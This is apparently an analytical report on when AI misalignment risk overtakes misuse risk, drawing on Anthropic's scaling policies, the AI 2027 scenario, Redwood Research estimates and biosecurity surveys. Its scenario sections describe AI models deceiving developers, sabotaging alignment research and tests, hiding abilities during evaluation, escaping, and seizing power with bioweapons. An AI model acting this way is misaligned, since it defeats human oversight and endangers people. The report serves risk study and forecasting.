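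Anthropic also expected that AI would first raise the risk from non-state attackers, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. It excluded from this category about ten groups with state-level resources or state backing, and deferred measures against those groups and against states to higher safety levels. The policy gives no reason for this order, but one follows from Amodei's testimony. If a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back, a model that supplies that knowledge helps an amateur far more than it helps a government that already employs specialists.

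Anthropic's early thoughts on ASL-4 suggest that misuse is the greater danger until at least some way into that level. At ASL-4, misuse could kill millions of people, but people could still stop a self-replicating model. An AI takeover would need something like a system that might withstand all of humanity's efforts to stop it, and Anthropic placed such systems only above ASL-4. This is weak evidence, because the company described its ideas about higher levels as so speculative that they would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. A model that people can stop might also do enormous damage before they stop it.

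A third possible trigger for ASL-4 was that stealing the model would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. Misuse could then lead to misalignment, since the thieves might use the model to build a more dangerous system that they couldn't control.

At ASL-4 Anthropic also expected to need positive evidence that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. It warned that a misaligned model at this level might know enough about its situation to hide its abilities during some tests. Weaker models don't do this when tested for weapons knowledge, so work on misuse gives little practice for this part of the misalignment problem.

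### The 2024 version and the demotion of autonomy

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that comes closer to putting misuse first. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the change as "a more flexible and nuanced approach". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has two capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

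A model reaches the weapons threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needs the full ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. A model reaches the AI research threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. It then needs at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also expected to require a strong case about the risk that such a model pursues misaligned goals, but it postponed the details.

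Anthropic replaced autonomous replication as a trigger with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can independently do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. The 2023 test used tasks of the same length, so the company would begin to look more closely at about the same level of ability as before. But under the old policy, a model that qualified for ASL-3 had to have ASL-3 safeguards, and training had to pause if they weren't ready. Under the new one, Anthropic would "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, and would then test for the full research threshold and decide on the safeguards that go with it.

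*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that apart from a parenthetical remark about autonomous replication, the new policy contains nothing about models that copy themselves out, scheme against their developers or need to be controlled. It also points out that the old policy covered "containment" as well as security. Anthropic's 2023 examples of containment risks included a model escaping on its own during internal use. The 2024 security standards are meant to keep malicious outsiders and insiders away from the model, which is a different problem from stopping a model that tries to escape.

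Other critics thought Anthropic had replaced an early warning with a late one. They argued that a model that can replicate itself is already worrying and one that can do AI research might bring about loss of control, so a company should act before a model gains the more dangerous ability. One reasonable answer is that Anthropic had already judged in the 2023 text that low-level autonomy was not dangerous in itself. That text also required evidence about misaligned goals at ASL-4, so the 2024 version did not postpone this requirement as much as the critics suggested. But the answer works only if the checkpoint leads to real preparation before models reach the research threshold, and the policy made that an aim.

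People also disagreed about how strict the original threshold had been. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 autonomy by success on the listed tasks, but elsewhere in the policy it described the same tasks as warning signs, deliberately set below the level of real concern. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concluded that the company hadn't clearly changed its policy, because the warning line applied to the five sample tasks, not to the wider class of tasks on which the threshold was based. But the commenter thought Anthropic had either used a poor warning test or come to see the five tasks as very easy examples of that class without saying so in its report. This settles part of the argument about the old threshold but doesn't affect the objection to the new one, which no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards.

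The 2024 policy implies a later onset for misalignment. Anthropic gave an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as an example of the "future risks" to which it expected to adapt its framework, while its misuse safeguards had a defined trigger and a defined standard. As with Google's thresholds, however, helping an amateur with a weapon and doing a junior researcher's job are different skills, and a model could in principle reach the research threshold first. Cyberattacks show how uncertain even the misuse side was. The 2023 policy had listed them with biological weapons among the misuse dangers it would test for, and the 2024 version moved them to a list of capabilities that needed more investigation before the company could set a threshold. (In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, turned some of its own commitments into recommendations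 for the whole industry.)

### Tripwires and a checklist

Two other pieces from 2024 ordered the dangers by AI capability and gave no dates. Holden Karnofsky, whose nearcasts had put misalignment first, published *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* in December. If an AI has a tripwire capability, its developer should have particular protections in place before going further. Most of his candidates involve people doing harm: a non-expert getting advice on a chemical or biological weapon, a state with moderate resources improving its weapons or hacking, or a propagandist persuading more people for less money. Misalignment comes up mainly in the last candidate, AI that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

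Karnofsky's list doesn't rank the risks, so its larger number of misuse entries doesn't mean that misuse is the greater risk. Tripwires have to be abilities that a developer can test for, which favours dangers that involve a specific task. It is easier to test whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent than whether it would act against its developer given the chance. A count of the thresholds in policies of this kind would therefore put misuse ahead only because it is easier to test for.

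In September 2024, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist*, which sets out what a company like his would have to get right. He divided it into three periods. In the first, AI is not yet transformative, and most of the work is preparation. In the second, AI is beginning to transform the world, and developers rely on it to do much of the remaining safety research, so they must be able to trust it by then. The third begins once AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman linked the second period to ASL-4, which agrees with the sketch in Anthropic's first policy. This implies that misalignment becomes a high-stakes problem when AI becomes transformative, and that the work of preventing it has to come earlier. Bowman's list therefore doesn't support leaving alignment until misuse is under control, even if misuse is the nearer danger.

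### Misalignment as the first hurdle

The opposite ordering comes from following a single advanced AI system through its life. It may turn out misaligned when its developers train it. If they make it do what people want, they release it, and someone may misuse it. If society prevents misuse too, the system and others like it spread through the economy and the armed forces, where people may gradually hand over so many decisions that nobody is in control. Competition makes every stage more dangerous because a company or government that stops to be careful may fall behind.

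This sequence helps identify what remains to be done after alignment succeeds. An aligned AI does what its controllers want, and some controllers want terrible things. They might use swarms of autonomous drones to kill on a huge scale, or run a surveillance state so effective that no opposition could remove it. The sequence has an obvious weakness as a forecast, which people who use it have acknowledged. Someone could misuse a different and much less capable system than the one that might take over.

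The argument for putting misuse first is that catastrophic misuse should become possible with less capable AI than catastrophic misalignment would require. A human attacker already has a goal and money, can do physical work, and perhaps has a laboratory, so the AI has to supply only what is missing. A misaligned AI would have to supply nearly everything itself and get past developers who can inspect it and switch it off.

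For the most capable systems, the dependence is reversed, because misuse requires that alignment has largely succeeded. A dictator can't use a superhuman AI to seize the world unless it obeys him, and until someone solves alignment, he runs the same risk as everyone else that it won't. Any plan that covers such systems therefore has to address alignment first.

The expected misusers also differ. Amodei's statements and Anthropic's policies mainly concern individuals and small groups who gain an ability that governments already have. Those who study misuse after alignment are often thinking of governments. Some worry most about war, partly because new technologies have often been destructive in war, and partly because AI-designed pathogens and autonomous cyberweapons look feasible fairly soon. Unlike nuclear weapons, these might be cheap to develop and hard to regulate. Drone armies worry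 them less in the near term, since somebody has to manufacture the drones. They are unsure about AI in military command, which might make decisions more careful but could also let a crisis escalate faster than anyone can stop it.

Several of the weapons on that list don't need transformative AI. The people who start by assuming that alignment is solved also expect many of the most dangerous capabilities to arrive before AI is transformative. They assume alignment to isolate the harm that people would still do, without making any claim about dates.

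The two orderings therefore mostly fit into one sequence. First, weak AI helps people cause disasters. Later, AI becomes capable enough that misalignment is the greater danger. If developers then align it, misalignment risk falls and misuse is again the main danger, this time with far more powerful AI. Karnofsky's nearcast covers only the last two stages because it begins with a company about to build transformative AI.

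On this account, misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk and later falls below it again. As an invented example, suppose the misuse hazard stays at 1% a year, while the misalignment hazard is zero for five years, 4% a year for the next three, and 0.1% a year after developers solve alignment. The misalignment hazard is then higher than the misuse hazard from the start of Year 6 to the start of Year 9. Its cumulative risk becomes higher during Year 7 and stays higher until Year 13, more than four years after its annual hazard has fallen below that of misuse.

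Whether the reversal happens depends partly on how misuse is defined. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a government misuses AI if it steals a company's model and uses it against its neighbours, but not if it builds its own AI to crush its opponents. Much of what worries people about the world after alignment is solved resembles the second case. If these cases are excluded, misuse risk may never exceed misalignment risk again, even if people remain a greater danger than misaligned AI.

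## Scenario forecasts that date each danger, 2025–2026

The safety policies of 2023 and 2024 tied each danger to a level of AI ability without predicting when models would reach it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also gave dates. Its scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through several generations of AI models. It covers what each model can do, who has access to it, and whether its goals match those of its developers.

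AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors started from the spring of 2025 and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then discarded the result and started again several times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, OpenBrain races on, and in the other, it slows down.

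*AI 2027* gives no date for when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk, but its story is detailed enough to imply one. The story's dates follow the path its authors thought most likely. Their median forecasts were already somewhat later in April 2025, and they have revised them since.

### Five models in two years

The table lists what each model could contribute to either danger. The AI R&D multiplier here covers only algorithmic progress, which the authors assume is about half of all AI progress.

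| Date | Model | Multiplier | Hacking and weapons | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Matches a top professional team on four-hour hacking tasks; could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | Flatters its users; lies in a few staged tests |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once | Mostly aligned, but might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company |
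| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Better and faster than the best human coders | Misaligned, but not plotting against the company |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini, a cheaper public version | – | Can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon | – |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | "Off-the-charts" bioweapons ability | Knowingly works against the company |

In AI 2027, unmitigated misuse risk begins in late 2025 with Agent-1, which could help terrorists because it has PhD-level knowledge of every field and can browse the web. That date falls within the two-to-three-year window that Amodei gave the Senate in July 2023. OpenBrain assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse malicious requests, and releases it to the public in early 2026. The remaining risk depends on how reliably the model refuses.

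Misalignment risk begins over a year later, at first only as an ability to survive outside the company's control. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though nobody knows how well it could keep this up over several weeks. *AI 2027* says these tests don't show whether the model would want to escape. The ability resembles the "autonomy and replication" danger in Anthropic's first scaling policy. OpenBrain responds to the finding by keeping the model to itself.

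In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 the next month. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers in less than two hours. The theft is not itself misuse, but it leads to harm indirectly. DeepCent uses Agent-2 to speed up its own research and is only two months behind by the autumn. OpenBrain's leaders cite this as their reason for not stopping when they suspect that their own model is misaligned. The failure to stop human thieves therefore makes a misalignment catastrophe more likely.

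Computer security matters for both dangers in other ways too. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario Dean co-wrote, covers how well AI companies can protect their models from theft and how likely an AI is to succeed if it tries to seize control of the servers it runs on.

### Dating the crossover

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-3 will stay inside OpenBrain for the foreseeable future, so in April 2027 the company's safety team puts "less emphasis on the usual defenses against human misuse" and concentrates on preventing misaligned goals. This is the closest the scenario comes to stating a crossover. But the team's priorities are a poor guide to the size of either risk, because keeping a model in-house makes it harder to misuse whether or not the model itself has become more dangerous.

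Misuse becomes a danger again in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. After an outside evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, it appears frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain had removed such data from Agent-3's training, but according to a note in *AI 2027*, it is fairly simple to collect the data from the internet and put it back. The government believes that terrorists with the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation, but they don't obtain them. The model runs on OpenBrain's servers and strongly resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

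In July, unmitigated misuse risk is enormous, but OpenBrain's mitigations have almost eliminated it. Misalignment risk might already exceed the residual misuse risk by the summer, since even a modest chance of misalignment would be greater. Unmitigated misuse risk probably remains greater than misalignment risk until at least September.

September is the most natural date for the crossover because Agent-4 is the first model in the story that deliberately works against its developers. It also runs much of the company and handles its cybersecurity. This date would put the crossover a little under two years after the onset of misuse risk, which fits Amodei's remark at the Senate hearing that truly autonomous AI might not take much longer to arrive than biological risks.

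The story also implies a capability level for the crossover. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August and 50 in September, and the first model that plots against its developers appears between those two levels. At multipliers of 3 and 10, two of the levels for which Redwood Research estimated misalignment risk, OpenBrain's best models don't plot against their developers. The risk at those levels could still be above zero, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to choose one outcome for each model.

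### Why Agent-4 turns against its developers

The September date depends on a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals. In *AI 2027* the process has several steps:

1. A model learns to predict text, which makes it able to imitate many kinds of author but gives it no lasting goals.
2. OpenBrain trains it to behave like a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works.
3. OpenBrain then trains it to complete long, difficult tasks. This rewards habits such as gathering resources and impressing people. At first the model does these things in order to be a better assistant, but the habits gradually become goals of their own.
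4. Agent-3 comes out of this training honest only about what its trainers can check. It tells people what they want to hear, but it has no larger plan.
5. Agent-4 goes through much more of the same training. Agent-3 helps to supervise it and isn't clever enough to tell good behaviour from the appearance of it.

By the end, the copies of Agent-4 collectively know that their goals differ from OpenBrain's. They aim to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown. They don't try to escape, because a model that seems trustworthy will get to design its successor. They plan to make that successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

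"AI 2027" acknowledges that researchers disagree about what goals early AGIs would have, and that it adopts one hypothesis to be concrete. The dates for misuse are better supported because they depend mainly on what a model knows and can do, which evaluators can test and forecasters can extrapolate. Two people could accept every capability date in the scenario and still disagree about whether Agent-4 would be hostile. If it isn't, misalignment risk may not overtake misuse risk in 2027.

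An especially important technical assumption in *AI 2027* is that from March 2027, OpenBrain's models reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story considerably more hopeful. Misalignment could then begin on the same date but pose much less danger, because developers could catch it.

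### Why misuse never becomes a catastrophe

By December 2027 in the race ending, people remember the warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons as scaremongering because no such attack has happened. The lack of an attack needs explaining, given what Agent-1 could do two years earlier.

Part of the explanation is in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, gave his own opinions. He expects people to be alarmed by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking requires no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Governments would therefore have to confront dangerous AI first over cyberattacks, which are less deadly, and might have rules in place that help prevent bioterrorism by the time AI masters bioweapons.

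Alexander also thinks the leading companies will stay a year or two ahead of the best open models, which anyone can download and modify. The jump from human-level AI to superintelligence takes about as long. Terrorists would therefore be using models only a little better than those of 2025 while the companies had AIs far more capable than any human.

The size of this lead can affect the order of the two dangers, but the scenario is less clear about it. In early 2026 an open model already matches Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model only a few months before. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control of their future. By this report's calculation, an open model as dangerous as Agent-3-mini would have to appear within about five months of July 2027 for terrorists to have it while humans were still in charge. With a lag of one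 or two years, it would arrive in mid-2028 or mid-2029, too late to affect which danger came first.

Alexander describes the scenario as "agnostic" about whether an early bioterrorist might get lucky with a small boost from AI, so the lack of a biological attack in the story isn't a forecast that none will happen.

### The race ending and its biological weapons

In October 2027 someone leaks the safety team's concerns to the press. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its mind to sabotage the work. Probes that monitor its internal activity also flag deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms. In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

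Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. The two secretly make a deal, and in 2029 they persuade both countries to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly serves everyone. To take the land that people live on, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread undetected to almost everyone before Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

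These deaths count as misalignment, even though the weapon is a pathogen. An AI system knowingly causes them against the intent of the people who built it, and no human ordered them. But a forecaster who sorted catastrophes by weapon would count them as an engineered pandemic. The Persuasion Tournament had a similar problem, because its questions about AI and engineered pathogens overlapped.

Because both dangers involve the same weapon, some tests also can't separate the two risks. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen measures both how much damage a terrorist could do with the model and how much the model could do on its own. Training the model to refuse malicious requests protects only against the terrorist. Agent-5 is released to the public in 2028 after a formal argument that it would always refuse such requests, and nothing in the story suggests that the argument is wrong.

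Consensus-1 already controls the world before the pathogens are released. By 2029 AI systems have thoroughly captured political institutions, and everyone knows that people would lose a war against them. Better defences against disease might have saved some lives in 2030 but wouldn't have prevented the takeover.

The date of the catastrophe therefore depends on how catastrophe is defined. Loss of control happens around the end of 2027, and mass death, as in the tournament's questions about a tenth of humanity dying, follows about two and a half years later. A forecaster who fully accepted the race ending would put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2029 near 100% under the first definition and near zero under the second.

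### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They put the same questions to isolated earlier versions of the model, which contradict one another. This exposes Agent-4's deception, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is much less useful than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way. But people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot without getting caught, and the risk from misalignment falls sharply. Researchers use Safer-1 to work out better training methods, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and also has readable reasoning.

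Once OpenBrain can control its AI, the danger from people grows. In November 2027 some of the people in charge are fantasising about taking over the world. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, then wait while the government and the public came to depend on those AIs. This report would count that as misuse if they did it without the company's knowledge, but not if the company's leaders did it as company policy.

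Nobody attempts it, partly because the return to readable reasoning makes hidden loyalties easier to detect. This safeguard reduces both misalignment risk and one kind of misuse risk. This is the reverse of the 2022 LessWrong argument that solving misuse would almost certainly solve misalignment too.

By February 2028 in the scenario, the potential for misuse is greater than ever. When researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it produces plans for a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Such an organism is built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Only the small group that controls Safer-3 can use that ability.

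For OpenBrain's models alone, the slowdown ending has a second crossover. Misalignment is the main danger from about September 2027 to January 2028, and then misuse is again the larger risk. Both crossovers are only implied by the story. The second is less certain than it looks, because by April 2028 the AIs have written most of the evidence that Safer-4, OpenBrain's first superintelligence, is aligned, and the human researchers can no longer keep up.

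The second crossover disappears once China is included, because a company that solves alignment for its own models may still have to negotiate with another developer's misaligned superintelligence. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. Its next model, DeepCent-2, sabotages the tests that would have exposed it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4 grants it a share of the resources in space in return for its cooperation.

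The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which people stay in control. One reader thought this still made the slowdown ending seem too likely, since it depended on several miracles.

### Whether models become misaligned before they master bioweapons

*AI and Biological Risk*, a LessWrong post, estimates when AI will cross various thresholds of biological ability. Its author wanted to use the estimates to forecast a yearly hazard rate for AI-enabled biological catastrophes. In the comments, people disagreed about whether the danger from misuse or from misalignment would come first.

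A commenter argued that in *AI 2027*, models would become misaligned before they became superhuman at designing bioweapons, so they might be no more faithful to a terrorist than to OpenBrain. As the commenter read the scenario, models match a professional bioweapons researcher fairly early but become superhuman at the work only after Agent-3. Agent-3 already has a distorted version of the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it.

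The post's author disagreed about the capabilities and regarded Agent-3 as already a superhuman bioweapons researcher. The reply divided the danger into levels:

- Agent-1 could help a capable terrorist group obtain and use a known pathogen.
- Agent-2 could help experts with new kinds of bioweapon, but couldn't make a novice able to develop one.
- Agent-3 could probably help novices design new ones.

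The author also doubted that Agent-3's misalignment would hinder terrorists. Agent-3 doesn't seem capable or purposeful enough to resist attempts to modify it, and terrorists could lightly fine-tune a widely available model. They would probably be a few months behind the leading companies, since even a reckless company would hesitate to publicly release a model as strong as Agent-3.

This led the commenter to ask whether only models at the level of Agent-4 have an agenda of their own. The author answered that this depends on how consistently a model pursues its goals as well as on how capable it is. Agent-3 might lack the steady motivation to scheme, and even Agent-4 is not very consistent, though it is consistent enough to try to make its successor loyal. Both saw the relationship between ability and purposefulness as a crux. The period in which models can help terrorists but have no plans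 of their own is long if they become purposeful well after they become knowledgeable, and short or absent if the two develop together.

The scenario mostly supports the reply. Agent-3-mini can guide amateurs in July 2027, after a little extra training of the kind the author described. That is two months before a model plots against its developers. But the reply understates the case for the commenter's worry in one respect. Agent-3 is honest only about things its trainers could check, and an amateur can't check the design of a new pathogen. A model with a habit of producing impressive-looking work might give a terrorist instructions that look right but fail. In the story, the evaluator judges the instructions without having anyone follow them.

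The division into levels also helps date the onset of misuse, which a single rating for each skill would obscure. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, another reader thought it might be defensible to rate AI coding as "20% of the way from an amateur to a human pro", but found models good at standardised projects and hopeless at most others. Biological skill could be similarly uneven, with a model that knows the literature thoroughly but can't diagnose a failed experiment. Misuse risk begins in late 2025 if the concern is a skilled group with a known pathogen, but not until 2027 if it is an amateur with a new one. The later date shrinks the gap before misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk from nearly two years to a few months.

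### What the most likely path leaves out

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent. For example, *AI 2027* shows that models could have the ability to help terrorists for two years without a catastrophic attack happening, and that a misaligned AI could do nothing alarming until it was too late to stop it. It doesn't show how probable either is.

The method is also biased in how it treats the two dangers. An author who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will leave out anything improbable at each step, even if it is likely to happen eventually. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 5% a month from late 2025. The most likely outcome each month would be no attack, so the story would never include one, even though the cumulative risk over 22 months would be about 68%. The authors revised their story repeatedly and would probably have noticed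 a danger that large, but they could easily have left out one with a cumulative risk of 10% or 20%.

Misalignment is easier than misuse to include in the story. Agent-4's hostility is the expected result of its training and a lasting condition rather than a sudden event, so once the authors think it more likely than not, they include it from then on. A reader who compares the dangers by how much of the plot they occupy will therefore underestimate misuse. The September crossover is better evidence of when the authors expect misalignment to become serious than of how large misuse risk is at that time.

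Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The two months between Agent-3-mini's release and Agent-4 would then become ten months at the slow end and less than two weeks at the fast end. Ten months would give terrorists a real opportunity to steal or copy a dangerous model before misalignment became the greater threat, but in two weeks they could do very little.

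## Published probabilities for each risk, 2025–2026

The AI 2027 scenario puts misuse and misalignment risk in order but gives no probability for either. Other researchers have published probabilities for one risk or the other, but none of them says when misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk. Redwood Research estimated misalignment risk at three levels of AI ability, without dates. Forecasters and biosecurity researchers estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, with and without AI help.

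### Misalignment risk at three levels of ability

Redwood Research ties its estimates to the AI R&D multiplier, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research.

| AI ability | Misalignment risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research 3x | 0.25% |
| Speeds up AI research 10x | 5% |
| Just able to automate AI research fully, so that people no longer add much | 25% |

The percentages are weighted by severity, so they also include lesser harms, such as an AI that secretly sabotages safety research but never seizes power. A 5% chance of an outcome one-twentieth as bad as takeover adds as much as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The implied probability of takeover itself is therefore at most the figure in the table, and may be much lower.

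Redwood Research's 0.25% estimate assumes the risk is "basically unmitigated" and covers only the danger from AIs at a multiplier of 3. A company that ignored misalignment at that level would probably also ignore it at 10, which suggests greater danger from later AIs. Redwood Research deliberately excludes that later danger from the estimate.

Multipliers from different authors aren't always interchangeable. The one in AI 2027 covers only the algorithmic half of AI progress. If the other half continued at its usual pace, a multiplier of 10 would make overall progress about 5.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's 5% can be combined with another forecast's date for "10x" only if both define "10x" the same way.

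### Why the risk climbs so steeply

Redwood Research thinks that more capable AIs are more likely to be badly misaligned. It worries that an AI could strategically deceive its developers without their noticing or training it out. This is easier for an AI that can reason at length in ways people can't read, an ability that should generally improve as AIs become more capable. Developers may also make AIs more capable through methods that worsen the problem, such as training on long tasks or replacing readable reasoning with neuralese.

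People will also trust capable AIs with more. When Redwood Research made the estimate, AIs had little access to high-stakes work, and people checked their output where a mistake would be serious. This was mostly because the AIs weren't good enough to be worth using more heavily. Later AIs will probably run on their own in huge numbers, with wide access, because that will be very productive.

A more capable AI has a better chance of succeeding if it turns against people. It might quietly weaken a company's computer security while doing its assigned work, or get copies of itself running outside the company's control. Even an AI that escapes from a reckless company would still have to outcompete humanity to take over, which is much harder than escaping.

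If these effects multiply, moderate growth in each one produces steep growth in the total. The estimate rises 20-fold between multipliers of 3 and 10, which would take only a 2.7-fold rise in each of the three effects. One reader of the essay pointed out that the effects also reinforce one another. People can supervise weak AIs fairly well both in training and at work, so when AIs become too capable for their supervisors, they gain more opportunity to do harm and are also more likely to come out of training misaligned.

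The steepness of the rise limits how much errors in the estimates affect the crossover. If the risk rises smoothly between 3x and 10x, each doubling of the multiplier raises it about 5.6-fold, by this report's calculation. If the estimates in that range were all five times too high, misalignment risk would reach any given level at a multiplier a little under twice as large. That could be a short delay if AI is improving quickly.

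Redwood Research also expects serious misalignment to become plausible, meaning over 5% likely, substantially before the total unmitigated risk is more than 3% as bad as takeover. An AI could have goals of its own for some time before it had the ability or opportunity to do much to pursue them.

If AIs keep reasoning in readable language, serious misalignment might become plausible only once they are already very capable and widely used. The gap between its onset and serious danger may then shrink or disappear. Redwood Research considers such a future substantially safer overall, so a short gap isn't necessarily a bad sign.

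A test for whether an AI might be misaligned should therefore give a warning before most of the risk arrives. Redwood Research thinks this makes the tests less important for deciding when to start worrying. By the time the risk is large, AIs will be so obviously powerful that it will be easier to argue for precautions. The tests would still help a company decide which weaker models it can trust to supervise stronger ones.

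The three numbers are one researcher's guesses. The three mechanisms explain why the numbers rise, but not why the risk at 10x should be 5% rather than 1% or 15%. Redwood Research calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the AIs, which people will be able to inspect once those AIs exist.

### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

Most published probabilities for misuse risk concern biology. The largest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

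The panel estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then re-estimated it under 13 assumptions about what LLMs could do by early 2026. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments. Superforecasters expected a smaller increase, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

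The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Most of the panel hadn't expected AI to do this until after 2030.

Read literally, the survey therefore puts the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But a forecaster who expects AI to pass the test in the 2030s, yet has to assume it passes in early 2026, will probably imagine AI that is far more advanced in other ways too. If the test was just easier for AI than people thought, passing it is a weaker sign of danger than the forecasters assumed.

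A later survey fits this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about nearly the same event in 2028. The median answer was still 0.3%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. This is only moderate evidence, because the panel was different and some members may not have known about the test. Their answers also varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

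The experts gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, which is lower than the 1.5% they gave for success on a written test, even though the real ability should be more alarming. The difference may just be noise in the medians of a small panel, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the scenarios.

The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. No developer could achieve this alone, because it depends on new laws and on other companies not releasing similar models openly, so a developer's own safeguards would presumably remove less.

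Like the Persuasion Tournament's pathogen questions, the survey doesn't isolate misuse. "Human-caused" includes accidental releases, as Parry and colleagues state for their survey, and events that don't involve AI. The increase over the baseline, 1.2 percentage points for the written test, is closer to the risk that AI adds, but it still includes accidents by people who had AI help.

### From ability to attacks

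Amodei's 2023 forecast gave a date for the arrival of a dangerous capability but did not estimate how many people would use it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this only for lone attackers, defined as up to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. His model counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the surveys.

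Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts with the number of people who have the means to attempt an attack. He estimates how many of them could make a virus without being stopped, how many would try each year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the outcomes in his simulations.

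| Scenario, before safeguards | Righetti: risk a year | Righetti: expected deaths a year | Experts: median risk a year | Experts: median expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous AI help | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 | 0.6% | 7,000 |
| AI also helps find new viruses | 1.3% (0.17–15%) | 52,000 | 0.8% | 68,000 |

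Righetti's coaching scenario requires AI to raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points in a trial, and to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He estimates that this increases the number of people who could make a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less inclined to attack than the trained biologists who could already make one.

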